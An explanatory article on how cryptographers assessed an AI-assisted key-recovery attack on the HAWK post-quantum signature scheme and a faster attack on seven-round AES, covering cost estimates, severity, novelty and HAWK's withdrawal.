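# Cryptographers' assessments of the Claude Mythos attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES

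## What was announced on 28 July 2026, and how cryptographers measure an attack

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Its researchers had found both with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not then on general release. One attack weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other speeds up an existing attack on a cut-down version of AES-128, a form of the most widely used symmetric cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published with two technical papers and working code, states that no production software would have to change. Cryptographers outside the company were publishing their own assessments by the next day.

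A visit to an ordinary website uses both kinds of algorithm. The browser first checks that it has reached the right site. The site's operator signs a message with a secret key, and the browser checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may know. This method is called a digital signature scheme. It is a type of public-key scheme, in which working out the secret key from the public key should require solving a mathematical problem believed to be hard. After this check, a symmetric cipher encrypts the traffic, with both ends using the same secret key.

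### HAWK

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use. Cryptographers call a scheme post-quantum if it is designed to stay secure against such a machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards are used well beyond the United States, already has post-quantum signature standards. In September 2022 it opened another competition, which according to Quantum Computing Report was meant to broaden the range of schemes beyond those built on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions.

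HAWK is an unusual kind of lattice scheme. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that HAWK's designers started from a very regular lattice and hid it behind a transformation. An attacker has to work out how the disguised lattice maps onto the original, which is called the lattice isomorphism problem.

In a two-dimensional toy version, the secret key is the pair of vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), which together generate every point of the square grid of whole-number points. The signer keeps the vectors secret and publishes their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3, which fixes the angle between them. Anyone can find a suitable pair by trial and error, and (1, 2) with (1, 1) works as well as the original. The real scheme uses 1,024 dimensions or more, where trial and error is hopeless, and has extra algebraic structure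 that keeps the keys short. An attack that finds the secret key, or another key that works equally well, is called a key recovery, and it lets the attacker sign anything in the victim's name.

HAWK was attractive because it was efficient. According to the HAWK team, the smaller proposed version has a 1,024-byte public key and a 555-byte signature, and an average desktop computer signs or verifies in under a tenth of a millisecond. HAWK uses only whole-number arithmetic, which helps on small chips because many have no hardware for floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions. In *Post-Quantum HAWK Signature Acceleration with RISC-V-Based Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Shrivastava and Banerjee (2026) compare HAWK with two other lattice schemes that NIST had chosen. They report that it has smaller keys and signatures than ML-DSA and avoids Falcon's floating-point arithmetic.

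HAWK was designed by ten people, whose affiliations are listed in the specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), as the companies NXP Semiconductors, NCC Group and PQShield, the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), and the universities of Leiden and Bordeaux. They proposed two parameter sets for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which aim at NIST's security levels I and V. NIST ties these levels to the difficulty of searching through every AES-128 key and every AES-256 key, respectively. The designers also published a challenge parameter set, HAWK-256, which is deliberately weak so that cryptanalysts can try their attacks in practice.

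HAWK entered the competition in June 2023 as one of 40 first-round candidates, seven of them built on lattices. By October 2024 it was the only lattice scheme among the 14 that remained. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named HAWK as one of nine schemes in a third round of about two years. In NIST's status report, NIST IR 8610, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) explained that they chose HAWK for its strong performance and its integer arithmetic. They asked for more work on the structured version of the lattice isomorphism problem that protects its keys, and wrote that a "primary challenge" for HAWK would be a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

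HAWK's designers, Bos and colleagues, had already listed the same point among the scheme's limitations, because cryptographers had only recently begun to base schemes on the problem. In the discussion under NIST's announcement, the cryptographer Daniel Apon took the sentence to mean that researchers around the world should do the work and NIST would judge their findings. Anthropic published ten weeks into the third round, and the designers withdrew HAWK a day later, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now notes.

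### AES and its rounds

AES has been a NIST standard since 2001, and few algorithms have had more scrutiny. It turns a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block under a secret key. AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key, does this in ten almost identical rounds, and versions with longer keys use 12 or 14. The Anthropic researchers Nasr and Carlini describe the rounds in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. In each round, the cipher replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with material from the key. The last round leaves out the mixing.

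A single round of AES would be easy to undo, and the cipher's strength comes from repeating it. Cryptanalysts have made almost no progress against all ten rounds. In the normal setting, with one unknown key, the best attack takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key, a gain of two bits. So researchers attack versions with fewer rounds. These reduced-round attacks let them develop techniques on an easier problem and indicate how far the best attack is from breaking the full cipher.

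That room is the security margin, and its proper size is disputed. In Aumasson (2019), *Too Much Crypto* and *6 years after too much crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson argues that designers are right to start with plenty of rounds, but that nobody reduces the number once it is known to be excessive. The slides for his talk *Too Much Crypto* show that attacks progress unevenly. The number of operations needed to attack five rounds of AES fell from 2^45 in 1998 to 2^16 in 2019, which is trivial for any computer. The attacks he lists on seven rounds all still require far more computation than any machine can perform.

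### The two results

In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis, both of Anthropic, describe a key-recovery attack that uses an automorphism nobody had exploited against HAWK before. An automorphism is a symmetry that maps a lattice onto itself, as a quarter-turn does a square grid. They estimate that the attack reduces the number of elementary logic operations, or gates, needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 to 2^108, and a HAWK-1024 key from 2^288 to 2^182. They also ran the full attack against HAWK-256 and recovered working keys for two public keys. The expected running time is about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026).

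The AES result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack from 2013. An attack of this type computes from both ends of the cipher and looks for a match in a large stored table. Nasr and Carlini describe a way to make the comparison without first trying all 256 values of one unknown key byte. They estimate that this makes the attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts. The attack still requires far too much computation for anyone to run.

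Anthropic says each result took roughly $100,000 of model usage. In its post, the company also mentions preliminary attacks on reduced-round versions of other ciphers, including 13 of LEA's 24 rounds and 6 of Serpent's 32, and says details will follow.

### What the numbers mean

The number of operations an attack needs varies so widely that cryptographers write it as a power of two, and often give only the exponent. If the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^128 operations, the scheme has 128 bits of security, and each additional bit doubles the work. Anthropic's headline figure for HAWK-256 is a fall from 2^64 operations to 2^38, which reduces the work by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million.

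A computer that performs a billion operations a second would finish 2^38 operations in about four and a half minutes and 2^64 in about 585 years. A million such computers, which a large state or cloud company could assemble, would finish 2^64 operations in about five hours. The same machines would need about 10^16 years for 2^128 operations, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. This is why 128 bits is a common target for long-term security, and why HAWK-256 was not a candidate for real use even before the attack.

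An "operation" has no fixed size in these estimates. One fast machine can do 2^38 basic operations in a few minutes, but the HAWK-256 program occupies 96 cores for hours. The 2^38 figure comes from a rule of thumb called Core-SVP, which ignores constant factors. At three billion clock cycles a second, the run uses roughly 2^52 cycles, or some 14,000 for each of the 2^38 "operations". Straznickas and Weis give figures for HAWK-256 both in Core-SVP, where the attack goes from 2^62 (the announcement gives 2^64) to 2^38, and in gates, where the same step of the attack goes from 2^74 to 2^52. The 2^108 for HAWK-512 is a gate count, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 2^38 for HAWK-256. Nasr and Carlini use another unit, one AES encryption, which they count as 160 table lookups.

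Besides time, an attack may need data, meaning messages encrypted under the victim's key, and memory for its tables. The AES attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which are messages the attacker picks and gets the holder of the key to encrypt. Frank Denis, a cryptographic engineer, calculates in *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) that streaming that much data at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. The HAWK attack needs no such data because it works from the public key, which is available to anyone.

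An attacker can often pay for less of one resource with more of another. Aumasson's slides list a 2013 attack on seven-round AES with 2^99 time, 2^97 data and 2^100 memory. The 2013 attack from which Nasr and Carlini start also takes 2^99 time, but with 2^105 data and 2^90 memory. Neither is simply the better of the two, and a claim that an attack is "the best" usually has a fixed amount of data or memory behind it. Nasr and Carlini's comparison holds the data at 2^105:

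| | Cost of the best attack before | Cost of the new attack | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512, key recovery | 2^150 | 2^108 | gates |
| HAWK-1024, key recovery | 2^288 | 2^182 | gates |
| AES-128, seven of ten rounds | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | AES encryptions |

For a public-key scheme, it also matters how fast the attacker's work grows with key size. Attacking HAWK requires finding very short vectors in a lattice, which takes about 2^(0.292 × β) operations under the Core-SVP rule, where β is the number of dimensions the attacker must handle at once. For HAWK-512, the new attack reduces β from 452 to 257, which lowers the exponent from 132 to 75. The work is still exponential in β, so doubling β doubles the exponent. Designers can counter this kind of attack with larger keys if users will accept them, but larger keys would not stop a polynomial-time attack. If the work grew as the cube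 of the dimension, for example, doubling the dimension would make the work only eight times greater, and no practical key size would be secure.

Some of these figures rest on proof and others on a heuristic, an assumption that seems to hold in practice but that nobody has proved. The figure of 2^108 for HAWK-512 relies on both. Straznickas and Weis prove that an attacker can recover a key by solving a shortest-vector problem, in at most 257 dimensions, no more than 2^21.9 times. They then use a published model to estimate that each solution takes 2^86 gates, not counting memory access. Multiplying the two gives about 2^108 gates.

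They also give a second figure of about 2^81, assuming that standard lattice-reduction methods behave on this lattice much as they do elsewhere. HAWK's designers used similar reasoning to reach their own figure of 2^150, so comparing 2^150 with 2^81 is more appropriate. The second figure also explains Anthropic's statement that the attack cuts HAWK's strength in half, since a fall from 150 bits to 81 is nearly half and a fall to 108 is much less.

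Cryptographers also distinguish a full break from a loss of security margin. After a full break, an adversary can defeat the scheme at the sizes its designers proposed. Anthropic's post mentions SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier post-quantum competition, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. Neither July result is a full break. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 lost many bits of security but are still impractical to attack, and the seven-round attack on AES does not weaken the ten-round cipher.

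### Who has commented

Several of the cryptographers who assessed the results had a stake in HAWK. Léo Ducas, a professor at Leiden who also works at CWI, is one of its designers, and the attack relies on a lattice algorithm he published. Thomas Pornin, whom the specification lists at NCC Group, helped design both HAWK and Falcon. Straznickas and Weis thank him and the rest of the HAWK team for reviewing their work. Daan van Gent has worked on attacking HAWK. He and Ludo Pulles, another of its designers, showed that knowing one additional automorphism would halve the scheme's bits of security (van Gent and Pulles, 2025).

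Cong Ling, of Imperial College London, was a competitor who had worked with colleagues on two other lines of attack. In June 2026 they conjectured that one of these would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, of Tampere University in Finland, tried to implement that attack with the help of AI models and reported in early July that it did not run in polynomial time. He describes this in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), the slides of a talk he gave that August. Daniel Apon, who took part in the May discussion of NIST's choices, once worked on NIST's post-quantum project and co-wrote its 2020 report on an earlier round.

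The others did not design the schemes under attack. Matthew Green teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University and writes the blog Cryptography Engineering. He says he has had access to at least one unreleased AI model, but not whose. Aumasson co-designed the hash function BLAKE2 and has argued since 2019 that AES could safely run with fewer rounds. Denis wrote libsodium, a widely used cryptographic library, and his account of the AES attack builds on an earlier explanation in Japanese by Satoru Kanno.

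## How serious the HAWK attack is

The day after the announcement, Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) described HAWK as "broken". Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that it was not completely broken. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because cryptographers use "broken" for failures of very different severity.

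### What counts as broken

In academic work, an attack breaks a scheme if it takes less computation than the designers said any attack would, even if nobody could run it. At NIST's security level I, an attack must require at least 2^143 gates, roughly the number needed to try every AES-128 key. Smith-Tone (2023), in *OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a message to NIST's public mailing list, applied that threshold to 3WISE, another signature candidate, and found that plain trial and error would take only about 2^131 gates. No computer can do that much work either, but the shortfall was still the first of three objections to 3WISE, whose submitter agreed that the scheme was insecure.

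HAWK fails the same test at both proposed sizes. HAWK-512 previously exceeded the level I threshold by seven bits and now falls at least 35 bits short. HAWK-1024 aims at level V, where an attack should take as much computation as trying all 2^256 AES-256 keys. The attack's 2^182 gates would fall short of that even if trying each key took only one gate.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls the result "a meaningful break of HAWK's security" and describes HAWK-512 as falling from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits. That comparison understates the drop, because the 128 counts AES keys and the 108 counts gates. If trying 2^128 keys takes 2^143 gates, each key takes about 2^15, so 2^108 gates are enough to try about 2^93 keys. Measured in keys, HAWK-512's security is now about 93 bits.

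Nobody could use the attack against either proposed version of HAWK, so most people outside the field would not call them broken. A million computers, each performing a billion gates a second, would need about ten billion years for 2^108 gates. Aumasson calls the attack impractical except against HAWK-256, which he describes as a toy version. Matthew Green says on Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack does not break HAWK "in the sci-fi sense", since its cost is still exponential.

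A polynomial-time attack would have been far worse, and for a few days in the summer it looked as if HAWK might face one. Ling and his colleagues had conjectured that the number of repetitions in their June attack would grow roughly as the cube of the dimension, or eightfold when the dimension doubled. Saarinen tested the attack on miniature versions of HAWK. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, and at size 16 none of 51 did. The quantity that governs the number of repetitions had grown about 360-fold, far more than the conjecture allowed.

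### The published costs

Straznickas and Weis give both a proved limit and a lower heuristic estimate for each proposed version of HAWK.

| | Before | With the proved limit | Heuristic estimate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 | gates, whole attack |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^146 | gates, whole attack |
| HAWK-256 | 2^62 | 2^38 | none given in this unit | Core-SVP, one lattice problem |

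Aumasson says, "speculatively", that HAWK-512 may have as little as 81 bits of security left. The caution is fair, since nobody has attacked HAWK-512 and the estimate comes from a formula. Straznickas and Weis write that the proper check would be a simulation on this type of lattice, which could move the result by about 2.4 bits either way. If the attacker finishes the attack by a more direct method, the totals rise to 2^85.5 and 2^153.6. But the designers' estimate of 2^150 rests on similar reasoning, so anyone who accepted it has little reason to dismiss 2^81.

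The lower figure also makes it harder to call the attack impractical, because the same million computers would finish 2^81 gates in about 77 years. This calculation is crude. A processor performs many gates in a single operation, which would shorten the time, and neither estimate includes the time needed to move data in and out of memory, which would lengthen it. Still, 77 years on a large but buildable set of machines is a poor margin for a signature standard that people would expect to use for decades.

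The technical paper gives 2^62 as the starting point for HAWK-256, while Anthropic's announcement gives 2^64. HAWK's designers estimated that an attacker would have to handle 211 dimensions at once, and the paper's figure comes from multiplying 211 by the Core-SVP factor of 0.292, which gives an exponent of 61.6. Anthropic does not show how it got 64. The most likely explanation is that 64 is the nominal strength of the challenge set, half of HAWK-512's 128-bit target, and Aumasson also describes HAWK-256 as having 64-bit security. If so, Anthropic is comparing a round target with a calculated amount of work. The difference changes the speed-up from about 17 million to about 67 million, which is not important.

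### Whether the attack halves HAWK's security

Anthropic says that its model cut HAWK's key strength in half, and Green writes that the attack roughly halves the number of bits. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles expected that finding another symmetry would give at least a quadratic speed-up. An attack would then need no more than the square root of the original number of operations, which at least halves the exponent, and so the number of bits.

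Halving the exponent cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. If the work falls from 2^150 to 2^75, the attacker does only 1/2^75 of the original amount. Even the proved reduction for HAWK-512, which is 42 bits, cuts the work by a factor of more than four trillion.

Whether the exponent has in fact halved depends on what one measures. The figures for HAWK-512 are:

| Measure | Before | After | Share left |
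|---|---|---|---|
| Block size (dimensions handled at once) | 452 | 257 | 57% |
| Gates to solve one lattice problem | 2^141 | 2^86 | 61% of the exponent |
| Gates for the whole attack, proved limit | 2^150 | 2^108 | 72% of the exponent |
| Gates for the whole attack, heuristic | 2^150 | 2^81 | 54% of the exponent |

The claim is based on the block size. For very large keys, the old attack needs a block size close to HAWK's size parameter (512 for HAWK-512), and the new one needs half that number plus one. At practical key sizes, the old attack already needed a somewhat smaller block size than that, so the improvement is slightly less than a factor of two. For HAWK-1024, the block size falls from 940 to 513, or 55% of its previous value.

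The proved total falls least because it allows for far more repetition. HAWK's designers assumed that an attacker would solve 512 lattice problems, which adds nine bits to the 141 for a single problem, for a total of 150. The proof for the new attack allows for nearly four million problems, which adds about 22 bits. About 13 bits of the remaining security therefore come from a cautious limit in a proof. In the demonstration on HAWK-256, a single large search was enough for the most computationally demanding stage, which suggests that the limit is higher than necessary.

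The heuristic estimate puts the block size at 205 and counts 512 repetitions, as the designers did. It leaves HAWK-512 with 54% of its bits of security and HAWK-1024 with 51%. "Halves" is therefore a good description of what the attack probably does, but it overstates what its discoverers have proved. The HAWK team was more exact in its 29 July statement, saying that the attack approximately halves the required block size, according to The Hacker News.

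### Why the designers withdrew HAWK

The team made that statement in a post to NIST's mailing list withdrawing the scheme. It had confirmed the attack and concluded that two straightforward repairs, doubling HAWK's parameters or moving to "higher-rank modules", would each make HAWK uncompetitive. HAWK's secret key is a two-by-two table of polynomials, and a higher rank means a bigger table.

The withdrawal came about 17 hours after Anthropic's post to the list, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells inventories of the cryptography its customers use. The designers had much longer than 17 hours to consider the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June.

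Users who wanted level I security could have moved from HAWK-512 to HAWK-1024. Under the new attack, HAWK-1024 has a block size of 513, which is larger than the 452 that HAWK-512 had before. Its proved figure of 2^182 is well above the level I threshold of 2^143, and its heuristic figure of 2^146 is just above it. Users who wanted level V security would have needed a HAWK-2048, which the team had never proposed.

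HAWK's small size was the main reason to want it. Saarinen writes that many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, and it avoided Falcon's floating-point arithmetic. A HAWK-512 public key and signature together take up 1,579 bytes, and doubling the parameters at least doubles that. Qtonic Quantum reports that a participant in the mailing-list discussion found the combined key and signature size of HAWK-1024 roughly equal to that of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the ML-DSA standard. Because ML-DSA is already a standard and also needs no floating-point arithmetic, a designer choosing between the two for level I security would have had little reason to pick HAWK.

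Qtonic Quantum takes the comparison further and argues that HAWK was "already marginal" before the attack. That is hard to accept, because ML-DSA-44 aims at NIST's security level II and HAWK-1024 aimed at level V. Their equal sizes favoured HAWK until the attack undermined its security estimates, and counted against it only afterwards. NIST had also chosen HAWK for its performance only ten weeks before the attack.

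Straznickas and Weis write that HAWK could also have escaped the attack by using a different number system. HAWK's is built on a power of two, and systems built on powers of a single odd prime lack the extra symmetry. They estimate that a weaker relative of the attack would still reduce the block size in those systems to about 72% of what HAWK's designers had counted on, so the gain would have been limited. The designers would also have had to rebuild the scheme around different arithmetic.

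Green reached the team's conclusion independently. He writes that doubling the key size could fix HAWK in theory, but that the scheme is "entirely motivated by being more efficient than alternatives" and is much harder to justify without that advantage. He calls the result very meaningful because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard.

Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, gives much the same account. He says that people can still use HAWK securely, but not efficiently enough for it to compete. The designers deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and knew this was risky. "We went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods," he told Leiden University. Ducas has an interest in a mild verdict, but Green and Aumasson, who have no stake in HAWK, describe the damage similarly.

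### Why Falcon and ML-DSA are unaffected

Straznickas and Weis give two reasons why the attack fails against Falcon. Falcon is the obvious scheme to worry about because it uses the same number system as HAWK and so has the same symmetry.

One reason the attack does not work on Falcon is that Falcon publishes less about its secret vectors than HAWK does. In the two-dimensional toy version of HAWK, the signer publishes the lengths of the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) and the angle between them. The attack depends on this information. A Falcon public key is a single polynomial computed from part of the secret key, and secret keys whose vectors have quite different lengths and angles can share the same public key, so an attacker who has only the public key cannot set up the attack's equations.

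The other reason is that the parallelogram with sides (2, 1) and (1, 1) has an area of exactly 1, and the corresponding quantity is also 1 in every real HAWK key. This guarantees that the vector the attacker wants is among the shortest in its lattice, so a search for short vectors will find it. In Falcon that quantity is a fixed number much larger than 1. The corresponding vector is then longer than the shortest vectors expected in a random lattice of the same density, so such a search would not be expected to find it.

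Straznickas and Weis also tried several ways of adapting the attack to Falcon and report that none helps. These failed attempts do not rule out an attack on Falcon by another route. The two structural reasons are stronger evidence, but they apply only to this method. Green agrees that the attack does not transfer, because Falcon depends on a different hard problem.

ML-DSA is even less like HAWK. Leiden University explains that HAWK hides a very regular lattice, whereas other lattice schemes rely on random structures. Without a hidden regular lattice, an attacker has no known symmetries to look for. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) had already noted in May that HAWK rested on different assumptions from both ML-DSA and Falcon. The other eight third-round candidates do not use lattices.

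Anthropic describes the attack as specific to HAWK, which is correct for the schemes now under consideration. But the proof covers every power-of-two size from four upwards, not only HAWK's particular parameters, and Straznickas and Weis expect the method to work in many other number systems too. Designers of new schemes similar to HAWK will have to allow for the attack. Ducas still thinks the research direction has a future, and says the attack exposed a weakness in one design, not a failure of the underlying mathematics.

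### How it compares with earlier breaks

People working without AI have done much worse damage to NIST candidates. In February 2022, Ward Beullens published an attack on Rainbow, one of the three signature finalists in NIST's earlier competition. The attack recovered a secret key at security level I in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, an encryption candidate, in about an hour. Both attacks worked at parameter sizes the designers had proposed for real use. The SIKE attack also ran in polynomial time, so larger keys would not have made the scheme secure.

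The attack on HAWK is much less severe than an earlier attack on EHTv3, another lattice signature scheme, because nobody has recovered a key for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024. The practical part of the HAWK attack is on HAWK-256, a version built for cryptanalysts to practice on, and takes about 355 core-hours (3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 cores). Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported a working forgery against EHTv3 at its real level I parameters. It took about 122 core-hours, although the attacker first had to collect 500,000 signatures.

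Of the two breaks from 2022, Rainbow's is the closer parallel to the HAWK attack. Both attacks are exponential, and Rainbow's designers could have chosen larger parameters, though this would have made it less efficient. Rainbow was an elaboration of an older and simpler scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which survived and is a candidate in NIST's current third round.

Two other signature schemes lost comparable amounts of security to attacks that drew much less attention. Sauerbier Couvée (2025), in *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2*, announced an attack that left the smallest version of RYDE with 104 bits of security, close to the 108 of HAWK-512. RYDE did not reach the third round. In February 2026, Le, Bros and colleagues (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, estimated that their attack reduced one version of SNOVA from 310 bits to about 181, a larger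 drop than HAWK-1024's, from 288 to 182. NIST advanced SNOVA to the third round three months later.

A withdrawal is also not a reliable measure of how badly a scheme has failed. The submitter of 3WISE accepted that it was insecure but kept it in the competition, hoping that people would learn something from studying it. *OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Lequesne and Tillich, 2018) presented an attack on Edon-K, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition. Its designer, Danilo Gligoroski, wrote that year that there were several ways to repair the scheme, but he withdrew it so that cryptographers could spend their time on submissions that had not yet received much attention.

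## How new the HAWK attack is

The cryptographers who assessed the attack broadly agree on how much it damaged HAWK, but they describe its originality very differently. Anthropic calls it a substantial research advance. Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK, told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing.

The disagreement is partly about the word "new". An attack can introduce concepts or methods that cryptographers did not have before, combine known tools in a new way, or establish a new fact about the scheme by whatever method. The HAWK attack contains little new mathematics. It combines known tools in a new way, with one original part. Its result is clearly new, because until the summer of 2026 the best published attack on HAWK's keys did not use the scheme's special structure.

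### The tools that already existed

HAWK-512 hides a 1,024-dimensional grid. The worry was that the module structure that keeps its keys short would also help an attacker. Ludo Pulles, one of the designers, asked on a slide at a workshop in Bordeaux in June 2025: "Does module structure introduce weaknesses?" A year later, nobody had shown that it did. Mureau and Pellet-Mary write in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* that the best known attack still ignored the structure and treated the lattice as an ordinary disguised grid.

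In 2023 Ducas proved that someone who knows a lattice is a disguised grid can recover the original grid by repeatedly finding shortest vectors in about half as many dimensions, or 513 for HAWK-512. Cryptographers had previously relied on experiments and estimates. Straznickas and Weis point out that the proof did not weaken HAWK, because its designers already assumed that an attacker would need only 452 dimensions in practice. In 2024 Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen extended Ducas's method to lattices that are almost grids.

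The other line of work concerned symmetries and began with a mistake in HAWK's design documents. The argument that HAWK signatures can't be forged relies on a game in which the attacker sees many short vectors and has to produce one more. The new vector must not be a mirror image of an old one, so the designers had to list every symmetry that anyone could compute from the public key. In 2024 Hengyi Luo and three co-authors found one missing from the list, the symplectic automorphism, which lets an attacker win the game trivially. The designers added it for the second round of NIST's competition.

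With that addition, the list for HAWK-512 contains 2,048 symmetries. The total number of symmetries of a 1,024-dimensional grid has over 2,900 digits, and an attacker who sees only the public key has no easy way to compute those not on the list.

Van Gent and Pulles asked in 2025 what an attacker could do with just one of the hidden symmetries. Their answer uses the way a symmetry splits a grid into smaller pieces. Pulles illustrated this in three dimensions with a symmetry that moves every coordinate one place along, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 3, 1). It leaves a point unchanged only if all three coordinates are equal, as in (5, 5, 5), and these points lie on a line. The points whose coordinates add up to zero lie on a plane at right angles to that line. An attacker who knows the symmetry can search the line or the plane and ignore the rest of the space.

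In the real lattice, the smaller of the two pieces has at most half the dimensions and still contains a very short vector that leads to the key. For HAWK-512, van Gent and Pulles estimated that an attacker with such a symmetry would have to handle 257 dimensions at once. Straznickas and Weis got the same number a year later. The size of the eventual speed-up was in print by June 2025, but only for an attacker who already had the symmetry.

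Van Gent and Pulles leaned towards thinking that no attacker would find a symmetry. They reasoned that if finding one were easy, the problem underlying HAWK would be easy too, and they took this as evidence that finding one is hard. But they added that it "may just as well be" that the problem was easier than people assumed. They also correctly expected that any symmetry an attacker did find would be highly structured and not random.

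They raised the question publicly, so anyone following the competition closely could have known what to look for. Pulles ended his Bordeaux talk with two possibilities, "World 1: HAWK is insecure", in which someone finds a symmetry outside the list, and "World 2: HAWK is secure", in which nobody can. He presented the work again in September 2025 at NIST's conference on post-quantum standards.

### What Straznickas and Weis added

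The attack must find a hidden symmetry and then use it to recover the key. Most of its parts have precedents in published work.

| Part of the attack | Earlier work | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A second lattice, computed from the public key, that contains a hidden symmetry | Related constructions, all using a different reversal of the number system | The construction itself |
| A way to search that lattice | Ducas (2023), Bambury and Nguyen (2024) | A proof that the search works on this kind of lattice |
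| A way from the symmetry to the key | Van Gent and Pulles (2025) | A proof in place of an estimate |

The new part of the attack comes from an operation that earlier attacks did not use. The numbers in a HAWK key are combinations of powers of one complex number, called the base here. This number system has exactly three reversals, which are operations that return every number to its original value when applied twice. The first, complex conjugation, replaces the base with its inverse. The second changes the base's sign, and the third does both.

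According to Straznickas and Weis, earlier attacks on this family of problems used only complex conjugation. They trace this to Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo, who in 2002 proposed extending their algorithm only to cases involving conjugation. Five papers from 2024 and 2025 also used only conjugation. Straznickas and Weis used the change of sign instead. Specialists already knew about this operation, but none had published that it leads to a second lattice, with half as many dimensions as the one HAWK hides, in which one of the shortest vectors reveals a symmetry.

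Van Gent and Pulles had calculated what an attacker could do with a symmetry, but had left open how much computation it would take to find one. If the search had required 452 dimensions, it would have taken as much computation as the old attack, and the symmetry would have given an attacker no advantage. Straznickas and Weis prove that the search needs at most 257 dimensions, the same as the stage that follows.

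HAWK therefore fits neither of Pulles's two worlds. Finding a hidden symmetry for HAWK-512 is still far beyond any existing computer, as World 2 requires, but it takes so much less work than anyone had calculated that the scheme lost roughly half its bits of security.

The attack did require some new theorems. Ducas's argument that his method makes progress at every round fails for the second lattice, which is a grid stretched in almost half of its directions. Straznickas and Weis replaced that argument with one adapted from Bambury and Nguyen. They also showed that the last stage of the attack works on an exact grid, so Ducas's proof applies where van Gent and Pulles had relied on a heuristic. Specialists routinely write proofs like these when they fit a known method to a new case. The proofs make the result more certain but don't give other cryptanalysts a new general method.

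The construction of the second lattice can more plausibly be called new mathematics, because Straznickas and Weis expect it to work in many number systems besides HAWK's. But it is a new use of an operation found in any textbook on such number systems, and the proofs of its properties in the body of the paper take only a few pages.

The discoverers themselves had some difficulty telling which parts of the attack were new. They thank HAWK's designers for helping them attribute its components properly, and remark that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder.

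### How big the missing step was

Green sees no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack. He thinks it extends well-known tools, and that its strength is that somebody applied them thoroughly. Saarinen titled his slide about it "I know this!" and wrote that "most ingredients were well known to the HAWK Team".

Ducas and Pulles, both members of the HAWK design team, between them wrote or co-wrote the work behind two of the attack's three main ingredients. Van Gent and Pulles also thank Ducas for discussing with them how hard it would be to find short vectors in their smaller lattices.

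Ducas told Leiden University that three or four attacks by other researchers had already come "very close". He does not name them, but about that many candidates have been published. Pulles's slides describe HAWK as having "dodged two bullets". One was Gentry and Szydlo's algorithm, which quickly solves a simpler version of HAWK's problem, in which the secret has one component instead of two. The other was a series of attacks from 2024 and 2025 that quickly solve the two-component version, but only in number systems that can be mapped into the real numbers, which HAWK's cannot.

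Two more results came close in other ways. In 2024, Luo and colleagues used a symplectic automorphism to undermine the original version of the game behind HAWK's security argument. In 2025, Clémence Chevignard and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover HAWK keys by solving a problem in a quaternion algebra, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for that problem. In a May 2026 report quoted by Straznickas and Weis, NIST still said that the earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system.

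The specialists have good grounds for calling the step small, but they all said so after seeing it, and hindsight makes a step look smaller. The 2025 paper is a better guide to how the problem looked beforehand. In it, van Gent and Pulles took their own result as evidence that finding a symmetry was hard.

HAWK's designers also had strong reasons to look for such a symmetry. An overlooked symmetry had already forced them to amend their security argument, and one of them had just shown that another would halve the strength of HAWK's keys. All the published results used in the attack had been available to them for about a year when Anthropic sent it to them in June 2026. Mythos took about 60 hours to develop the attack, with a human operator who was not an expert in lattices.

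A year without a discovery is evidence of difficulty only if people were looking for a symmetry. None of the cryptographers who have commented says how many people looked, or for how long. The group working on HAWK's underlying problem is small enough that the same names keep appearing. Mureau and Pellet-Mary helped write the quaternion paper and one of the attacks that HAWK "dodged", and Luo returned to HAWK in 2026. If only a handful of people searched, and each had other projects, an accessible symmetry could easily have gone unnoticed for a year.

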